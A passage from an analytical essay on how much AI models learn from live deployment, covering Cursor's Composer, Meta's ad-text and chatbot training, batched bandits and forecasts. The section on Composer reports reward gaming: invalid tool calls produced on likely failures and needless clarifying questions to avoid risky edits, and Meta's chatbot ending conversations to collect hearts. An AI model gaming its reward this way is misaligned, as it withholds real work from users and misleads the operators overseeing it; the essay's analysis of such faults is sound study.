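Cassano adds that people don't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation, and relies on live users only to improve a model that is already good. The chemical plant in Roesler's invented example divided the work the same way, making bold changes in the laboratory first and small ones in production afterwards.

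The published results fit this division. Composer 2 started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench. After further training on code and a large amount of simulated reinforcement learning, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. CursorBench points don't convert into edits kept by users, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the 2.28 per cent. But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* again credits larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods, and reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It doesn't list live learning, although a launch announcement may leave things out.

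Simulated training also raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts at a task. The higher best score suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Jackson and colleagues don't report best scores for live learning, so their users' feedback may only have increased how often Composer gave good answers it could already produce.

### How Composer gamed its reward

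Composer reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, with no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were useful, but nothing in the reward kept Composer from asking more and more of them, and the share of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

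Both faults were in the reward, so more users would have taught Composer the same tricks with less noise. Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning nevertheless makes cheating easier to catch. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and object when they can't. Each attempt to cheat therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". That is true only if the operator watches something besides the reward. The reward favoured the unnecessary questions, and Cursor caught them by tracking how often Composer edited code.

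### Meta's ads and chatbots

Meta has published more detailed results than Cursor, including error ranges. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest new wordings for ads. Advertisers on Facebook had often tried several texts for one ad while keeping the image and the audience the same. The researchers used the results of these trials to train a reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks. They then trained the language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

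The researchers tested the model for ten weeks in 2024 on 34,849 advertisers, who got suggestions either from it or from one that only imitated selected ads. The share of views that led to a click rose from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range for that increase from less than 1 to about 13 per cent. The range is wide partly because the researchers assigned each advertiser to a single model, which reduces the effective sample size. The ads also competed for the same viewers' attention, so the gain might shrink if every advertiser had the better model.

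Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a single round of learning from old data. They leave exploration, such as trying formats that no advertiser had used, to future work. The variation in their data came from people who rewrote whole texts and risked their own sales. Those changes were much bolder than the tiny ones in the argument about scale.

Another Meta team worked on the company's chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can mark a message with a heart. They do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million logged conversations to predict these hearts. They then trained two versions of the chatbot, one with a moderate weight on hearts and one with a heavy weight, and compared both with a baseline on at least a million prompts each:

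| | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in hearts | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% range | 0.7% to 19% | 19% to 37% |
| Change in helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" (baseline 0.72%) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even with a million prompts, the range is wide because they produce only about a thousand hearts. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true ranges are probably wider. The use of "bye" increased because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot could get more hearts by ending conversations. The version with the heavy weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had only typed gibberish.

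Meta's longest series of updates involved characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which Meta released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The paper compares the method to climbing a hill in unknown terrain by sampling points around the current position, which is close to how Box improved factories. For each new version, Meta gave about 10 per cent of traffic to the new model and 10 per cent to the old one for a week. Seven of the eight versions increased both how regularly and how much people chatted. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in regularity and 19.4 per cent in amount.

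The exception was version 12, which reduced use by 2.9 per cent. Its training had relied on a reward model that was accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, but on conversations from Meta's internal testing it did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the update had been too large. They now treat a rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

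Although Meta had millions of users for this product, it took its main reward from trained raters who compared answers. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy even after extensive filtering. Users mostly supplied realistic conversations for the raters to judge and served as a final test of each version.

### Where the variation came from

Apart from A/B tests of whole versions, none of these teams reports deliberately varying the answers that users received. Nie and colleagues did produce varied answers on purpose, but for raters to compare. The other three teams learned from users through variation that was there anyway:

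| Product | Source of variation | How user data entered training |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | The model's ordinary sampling | New rewards in each five-hour cycle |
| Ad texts | Advertisers' own rewriting | Logged clicks, in a single round |
| Meta AI | Answers from the live chatbot | Logged hearts |
| Chat characters | Several models, and prompts that asked for rewrites | Conversations for raters, plus some reactions |

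Sampling here means that a language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. Users receive this variation whether or not the operator learns from it, so the operator doesn't need to add any to start learning. But nearly all of it consists of answers the model was already likely to give.

The shopping site Taobao also reuses logged behaviour. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes its system for suggesting searches, which trains on suggestions that users clicked and on the top choices of the existing ranking model. The system then gets part of its reward from a model that predicts clicks. It can combine what worked before, but little in its training would lead it to suggest anything that past users did not click and the old model did not rank near the top. Roblox, by contrast, explores deliberately with Thompson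 sampling, but only among a few thumbnails for each game.

The live products therefore support a modest form of the argument about scale. Ordinary variation among many users is enough to make a good product measurably better, by a few per cent at a time and occasionally more. None of these teams directly tested the stronger claim, that scale makes up for caution in each experiment. To do so, they could have given two live learners the same users and let one vary its behaviour more, or kept the variation fixed and changed the number of users.

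### How many updates a short list needs

Cursor can update Composer 34 times a week, while Meta released a new version of its chat characters about every five weeks. Whether this difference matters depends on the problem. When an operator only has to choose from a short list of options, a few rounds of updates are nearly as good as thousands.

A *batched bandit* is a bandit that can change its choices only between batches of users. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied the case of two options in *Batched bandit problems*. The operator divides users evenly between the options until one is clearly ahead, then gives that one to everybody.

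Suppose there are *T* conversations and only one update, after the first *t* of them. If one option is terrible, the first batch can lose an amount proportional to *t*. The operator can then detect any difference larger than roughly 1/√*t*, but may choose wrongly if the difference is smaller. A wrong choice loses up to 1/√*t* in each later conversation, or *T*/√*t* in all. The two losses are equal when *t* is *T*^(2/3), which is about 215,000 for 100 million conversations.

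A second update helps a great deal. The operator can use a small first batch to eliminate terrible options and a larger second one to compare those that remain. The second batch can be large because every option still in it is fairly good. Repeating the calculation for more updates gives these worst-case losses, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Updates during 100 million conversations | Worst-case loss |
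|---|---|
| 1 | 215,000 |
| 2 | 37,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 13,000 |
| After every conversation | 10,000 |

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. They show that the number of batches only has to grow like log log *T* to match the best worst-case regret, apart from logarithmic factors. Squaring the number of conversations therefore calls for only about one more update.

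The worst case is a difference between options that is just too small to notice. If the options differ by a fixed amount, a learner that updates constantly can do much better than in the worst case. A learner that updates in batches needs about log *T* batches to match it, or 18 for 100 million conversations if constants are ignored. Thompson sampling also needs only about that many, according to *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021).

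Cursor could complete four updates in less than a day, and Meta's team in about five months. In the running example, an operator that tested 220 words alongside three other lengths could find it in one round. Giving each length 490,000 trials would take our product less than five hours.

### When each discovery opens the next

A short list works when every option is available from the start, but often some options become available only after earlier improvements. Suppose programmers let an assistant fix bugs unsupervised only after it is reliable at running tests. Until then, the operator has no unsupervised sessions to learn from, so it can't find out which kinds of bug the assistant handles badly. A billion users supply no more of this data than a thousand do, because none of them run such sessions yet. If a dozen improvements each depend on the one before in this way, the operator needs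 a dozen rounds.

More users can sometimes reduce the number of rounds if a copy can find two improvements by chance in one conversation. But if each improvement has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, finding them two at a time takes 100 times as many users and still leaves six rounds. Finding them three at a time takes 10,000 times as many users and leaves four.

A reward model is an easier way to save rounds. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps in a day or two by using predicted heart reactions instead of waiting for real ones. But the predictions are based on reactions to the old model's answers, so they become less reliable as the new model's answers change. Version 12 of Meta's chat characters moved too far from the old answers. To go further safely, the operator has to deploy the new model and collect new reactions.

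### Waiting for feedback

A round consists of the time it takes to collect enough trials, the wait for their results, and the time to train, test and deploy the new version. Having more users shortens only the time spent collecting trials.

Suppose each round needs four million conversations, as the experiment with five-word changes did, and that training, testing and deployment take four hours. Our product collects the conversations in 9.6 hours, and one ten times as large does so in about an hour. A task that needs 500 rounds in sequence, like the Sudoku training by Dailey and colleagues, would then take this long:

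| Feedback arrives after | Rounds a year, 10 million conversations a day | Rounds a year, 100 million conversations a day | Time for 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 | 1,470 | 10 months, or 4 with more users |
| 1 week | 48 | 51 | 10 years for both |
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 500 years for both |

Having ten times as many users more than doubles the speed when feedback arrives after an hour, but adds only three rounds a year when feedback takes a week.

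The operator can start a new batch of experiments every day while it waits for earlier results, so that results also arrive every day. Overlapping batches help when the operator has a long list of independent ideas to test, but not when each experiment depends on what the previous one found, because the operator has to design today's batch before last week's results are in.

It can also use an early sign in place of a slow result. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with *retention*, which they defined as a new user still being active in the second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher. That relationship held for a chatbot that wasn't trained to collect hearts. Once training rewarded hearts, the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions and ended more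 conversations early, which could make people less likely to come back. The researchers also found that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts are.

Feedback is likely to take longer to arrive as assistants take on longer work. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most sessions are short. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours, or less often. Cassano says Cursor is still trying to shorten its update cycle but will eventually have to lengthen it again for this reason.

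Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback reduces the number of trials needed in a round, but not the wait for their results. If it halved the four million conversations in the example, our product would save 4.8 hours per round. That is a third of the round when feedback takes an hour, but less than 3 per cent when it takes a week.

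## Forecasting how much deployment will teach

Knowing that a product has 100 million users isn't enough to forecast how much its model will learn from them. Companies don't publish most of the other numbers that matter, but even rough guesses at them show which ones will limit learning.

### From user numbers to a forecast

A forecaster can work through these steps:

1. *Interactions.* Count the interactions that involve the behaviour in question. Only a small part of an assistant's conversations concern refunds, for example.
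2. *Usable feedback.* Multiply by the share that end with a result the operator can see and may train on.
3. *Permitted trials.* Multiply by the share in which a copy may depart from the baseline, and note how large the departure may be.
4. *Shared conditions.* Estimate how much the effect varies from one day or year to the next.
5. *Segments.* Divide the trials by the number of segments that need separate answers.
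6. *Update rounds.* Divide the length of the forecast by the time that one round takes.
7. *Severe harms.* Divide the number of severe harms the operator would accept by the risk per trial. If this gives fewer trials than step 3, use the smaller number.

The number of trials in each segment is then

*m* = interactions × feedback share × trial share ÷ segments

and the estimated effect of a new option, compared with a well-known baseline, has a standard error of

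√(0.25/*m* + τ²/*T*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across days (or years), and *T* is the number of days (or years). If the operator moves a setting by *z*, the first term becomes 0.25/(*mz*²). As before, an effect counts as detectable if it is at least 2.8 standard errors.

The factors in *m* multiply, so an operator that gets twice as many users to share their results gains as much as one that doubles its users. The size of the change, *z*, has a squared effect, so halving it is equivalent to losing three quarters of the trials. If every new customer needs a separate answer, the number of segments grows as fast as the number of customers, which cancels the benefit of growth.

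The remaining factors impose ceilings, which more users don't raise:

| Source of the ceiling | What it limits | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conditions | The standard error stays above τ/√*T* | More days or years |
| Biased feedback | The error stays near the size of the bias | A different measurement |
| Waiting | Rounds can't exceed the period divided by the time for feedback and training | An earlier sign of the outcome |
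| Severe harms | Trials can't exceed the accepted harms divided by the risk per trial | Safer trials |

### Why 100 times more users give at best ten times the precision

The number of users affects only *m*, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of *m*. A hundredfold increase in users therefore makes an estimate ten times as precise if no ceiling applies. In the running example, 490,000 trials are enough to detect an improvement of 0.002, and 49 million are enough for one of 0.0002. Developers of the larger product can find improvements that developers of the smaller one would miss, but each is worth only a tenth as much to a user.

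### Three cases

The first case is a preference that most users share, such as answer length. Our product has ten million conversations a day, and 1 per cent of them end with a rating. Every conversation may be five words longer or shorter than usual, so each rated one is a trial, which gives 100,000 trials a day. If the slope varies between days as much as in the section on shared conditions, measuring it takes 56 days, which allows six rounds a year. With 100 times as many users, it takes about 16 days, which allows 22.

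The second case is a procedure specific to one firm. Its staff use the assistant to process 200 refunds on each of 250 working days, or 50,000 a year. They check half of the results, and the firm allows a departure from its usual procedure in one refund out of 50. That leaves 500 checked trials a year, enough to confirm a change that raises the success rate by six percentage points. If the firm compares ten changes, each gets 50 trials and must raise the rate by 20 points to be confirmed.

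Having 100 times as many users makes no direct difference here, because the new users work for other firms. They could help only by teaching the model how to adapt to a new firm. An employee's explanation of the procedure may also be more useful than all 500 trials.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel adds a limit based on computing costs. If a firm's knowledge requires its own full set of weights, those weights run efficiently only when they serve thousands of requests at once. He estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. A firm with 1,000 employees and one agent each would fall short of that, and an individual user with separate weights might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer.

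The third case is a business strategy that the operator can judge only after a year. Each year 100,000 small businesses take strategic advice from the assistant. A tenth of them share their accounts, and the operator may suggest an untested strategy to a tenth of those, so it gets 1,000 trials a year. Each trial scores 1 if profits rise and 0 if they don't. If all years were alike, the standard error would be 0.016. But a strategy that works in a boom may fail in a recession. If its effect varies between years by 0.05, the standard error is 0.052.

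A product with 100 times as many users could run 100,000 such trials, unless the risk of harm limits the number. If each trial has a 1 in 200 chance of bankrupting a business that would otherwise have survived, and the operator accepts at most ten such bankruptcies a year, it can run only 2,000 trials a year. That many trials would lower the standard error only to 0.051. Either product would need seven years to reach 0.02.

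| | Shared preference | One firm's procedure | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions a year | 3.65 billion | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with usable feedback | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Share allowed as trials | 100% | 2% | 10% |
| Trials a year | 36.5 million | 500 | 1,000 |
| Standard error after a year | 0.0020 | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| With 100 times as many users | 0.0011 | 0.022 | 0.051 |

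(The first column gives the error of a slope and the others the error of an option's effect, so the columns aren't comparable with each other.)

Adding users improves the estimate of the shared preference most. But because days vary, even that estimate doesn't quite double in precision with 100 times as many users. If every day were alike, it would become ten times as precise.

### What the millionth copy adds

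More copies also encounter more kinds of situations, which matters even when nobody is running an experiment. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected diminishing returns from this. He thought the first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and guessed that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies.

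Whether he is right depends on how many rare situations a job contains. As a simple model, let each agent meet one situation, and let the *i*th most common kind occur with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*a*. A large *a* means that a few common situations make up most of the job. The chance that the next agent meets something no earlier agent has seen is then:

| Agents so far | Few rare situations (*a* = 2) | Many rare situations (*a* = 1.2) |
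|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 11% |

Both columns follow a power law, as Patel guessed, but they lead to different forecasts. In the first job, the millionth agent adds almost nothing. In the second, a million agents still leave one situation in nine unseen, so a company with ten million would have a real advantage. Rare situations matter much more for full automation, because an assistant that works alongside a professional can leave unfamiliar situations to that person, while one that replaces the professional has to handle them itself.

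### Whether the leader pulls ahead

Patel also argued in December 2025 that the first company to make progress on continual learning wouldn't dominate the market, because rivals would work out how the feature was built and copy it. He pointed out that earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

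By the summer of 2026 he expected much more from deployment. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines AI at the end of 2027 improving mainly through its experience in use. *8 Predictions* says that being ahead will then be a growing advantage, because the best model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves it further. It also predicts that companies will release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. In such a market, that delay would have meant giving up four months of learning from users.

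Patel's earlier and later views are compatible if a better model opens up new kinds of work. Copies deployed late may add little to what a company knows about consulting, but the company whose model is the best consultant is the first to learn about running a whole department. The leader's advantage then depends on whether new kinds of work open up faster than rivals catch up on the old ones, and there is no good estimate of either speed.

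In the simplest case, having more users gives only a modest advantage by itself. A company with four times as many users as its rival can measure effects at most twice as precisely. The rival can match that precision by making changes twice as large, but this does four times as much harm to each of its users. If learning from users becomes important to competition, smaller companies will therefore have a reason to be less cautious.

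Companies can also try to make more of their feedback usable. Patel expects them to subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. For valuable work inside firms, where privacy concerns prevent most training today, getting that permission could matter more than attracting new users.

### Watching users or experimenting on them

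Patel's scenario for 2027 includes very little deliberate exploration, and nobody randomly assigns different strategies to different users. An agent works with someone for a week, changes its strategy when it runs into trouble, and gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. After a thumbs-up, training transfers what the agent learned to the model that everyone uses.

This kind of learning can still change an agent's behaviour a lot, because it makes successful methods more common. Suppose an agent uses method A in 90 per cent of sessions and method B in the other 10 per cent. A satisfies half of its users and B satisfies 70 per cent. If training copies the mix of methods found in the successful sessions, B's share rises to 13.5 per cent after one round. The odds of B against A grow by a factor of 1.4 each round, so B overtakes A in the seventh. If B started at one session in a million, it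 would need 42 rounds to overtake A, which would take nearly ten months if each session lasted a week.

More users don't reduce the number of rounds. They only make it more likely that a rare method occurs at all. With a million sessions a week, a one-in-a-million method has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring in a given week, and training can't reinforce a method that the agent never uses. Patel hopes for training that extracts the reasons for a success. That could need fewer rounds, but the success would still have to happen first.

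Patel mentions one way a model could explore more boldly, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of the work it has seen and practise there, trying far more strategies than it could in real use. He considers this idea much more speculative than the rest of his forecast.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, considers deployment even more necessary than Patel does, and expects it to be slow. He argues that AI models become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs there is no record of anyone doing them, so learning more from each example would not help with those jobs. For instance, the internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but nothing like the vast collection of working code from which models learned to program.

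Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. A simulator would need information about what customers want, some of which doesn't exist until they face a real choice. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would therefore get better at tests without getting much better at real work. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test.

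Reed's argument requires exploration in the full sense, because watching customers buy the existing product doesn't show whether they would buy a different one. But he doesn't discuss how far a deployed AI may depart from normal practice, and tiny departures would reveal little about the skills he has in mind. Those skills are mostly like the business strategy in the third case, where extra users hardly help.

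His weakest step is concluding from missing data that deployment is the only remedy. He admits that his claim about what companies lack is partly a guess. Companies can also pay for examples, and Patel's 2025 essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars they already spend on experts who write questions and model answers. Paying experts works for skills they can demonstrate, but it can't show how next year's customers will behave.

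Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that continual learning is the bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as saying that it fascinates researchers, but that companies only have to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". If he is right, an assistant could learn a firm's refund procedure by reading its files and instructions, without changing its weights or experimenting on users, and it would hardly matter that the firm can run only 500 trials.

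Patel answers this kind of argument by saying that notes can't teach everything. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once and leave written advice for the next. The computer scientist Bing Liu, whom Transformer also interviewed, sets a higher standard. He says a system that learns like a human would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

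Lambert's view is most convincing for knowledge that someone in the firm already has and can write down. It is less convincing for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how an untested strategy would turn out. A model can't learn that even by reading every document about the business, because someone has to try the strategy first.

### Other sources of progress

Deployment also has to compete with methods that are already improving models quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours. It is doubling about every 3.6 months,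 or increasing about tenfold each year.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of estimating how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Performance on ordinary work may also be far below what METR's results suggest. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolations from those results give horizons at 80 per cent success that are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. That gap leaves plenty to learn from deployment, although better simulated training might also close it.

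Most of this progress seems to come from research rather than from users. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Reed, by contrast, credits better data more than better algorithms. The two may partly agree, because researchers often count better data as algorithmic progress when it yields a stronger model from the same amount of computing.

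AI is also speeding up the research itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold back such research, though he thinks a shortage could still hold it back later. An automated researcher can run its next experiment as soon as a computer is free, whereas anyone running a live trial has to wait for the user's result.

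These advances are concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and may not have sped up as much on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between checkable tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

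Users' feedback could add most in open-ended work, because automatic checks are missing there. But much of that work takes a long time to judge, and its results depend on conditions that change. The most promising tasks for live learning are those that a person can judge within hours or days but a computer can't score, such as writing a clear report or making useful comments on a colleague's code.

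The end of 2027 therefore looks early for deployment to become the main source of improvement. The published gains from live learning, such as Cursor's, are mostly a few per cent, while models' time horizons grow tenfold in a year. These figures measure different things, and live learning may already contribute to longer time horizons. But for Patel's date to be right, the gains from deployment would have to grow very quickly, or progress from other sources would have to slow.

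### Measurements that would change the forecast

The most useful measurement would be a learning curve showing how much a model improves as it trains on more users' sessions. An operator could train copies of the same model on 1, 10 and 100 per cent of its live sessions and compare the results. If a tenth of the sessions produced nearly all of the gain, more users would add little, as Patel suspected in 2025. Steady growth in the gain would support his later view. Training another copy on simulated tasks for the same computing time would show whether the live sessions were worth using at all.

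Outsiders would also need to know how much customer use feeds into training. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their made-up example, a company spends 19 per cent of its computing power on serving customers and trains on 2 per cent of that. If a real company raised the share of conversations it trained on from 2 to 20 per cent, it would get ten times as many observations without adding users, and at best about three times the precision.

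The forecast for work inside firms should rise if a model that has learned from some firms needs fewer examples at the next one, and fall if each firm still has to teach the model from scratch. For outcomes that take a long time to appear, such as those of business strategies, the operator could repeat a successful trial a year later. If the effect is about the same, τ is small and extra users are worth more than in the third case.

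The operator could also test whether live learning gives the model new abilities, as simulated training seems to have done for Composer 2. It could give the model 100 attempts at each of a set of hard tasks before and after a period of live learning. If the model then solves tasks on which all 100 earlier attempts failed, deployment is teaching it more than the published results have shown.
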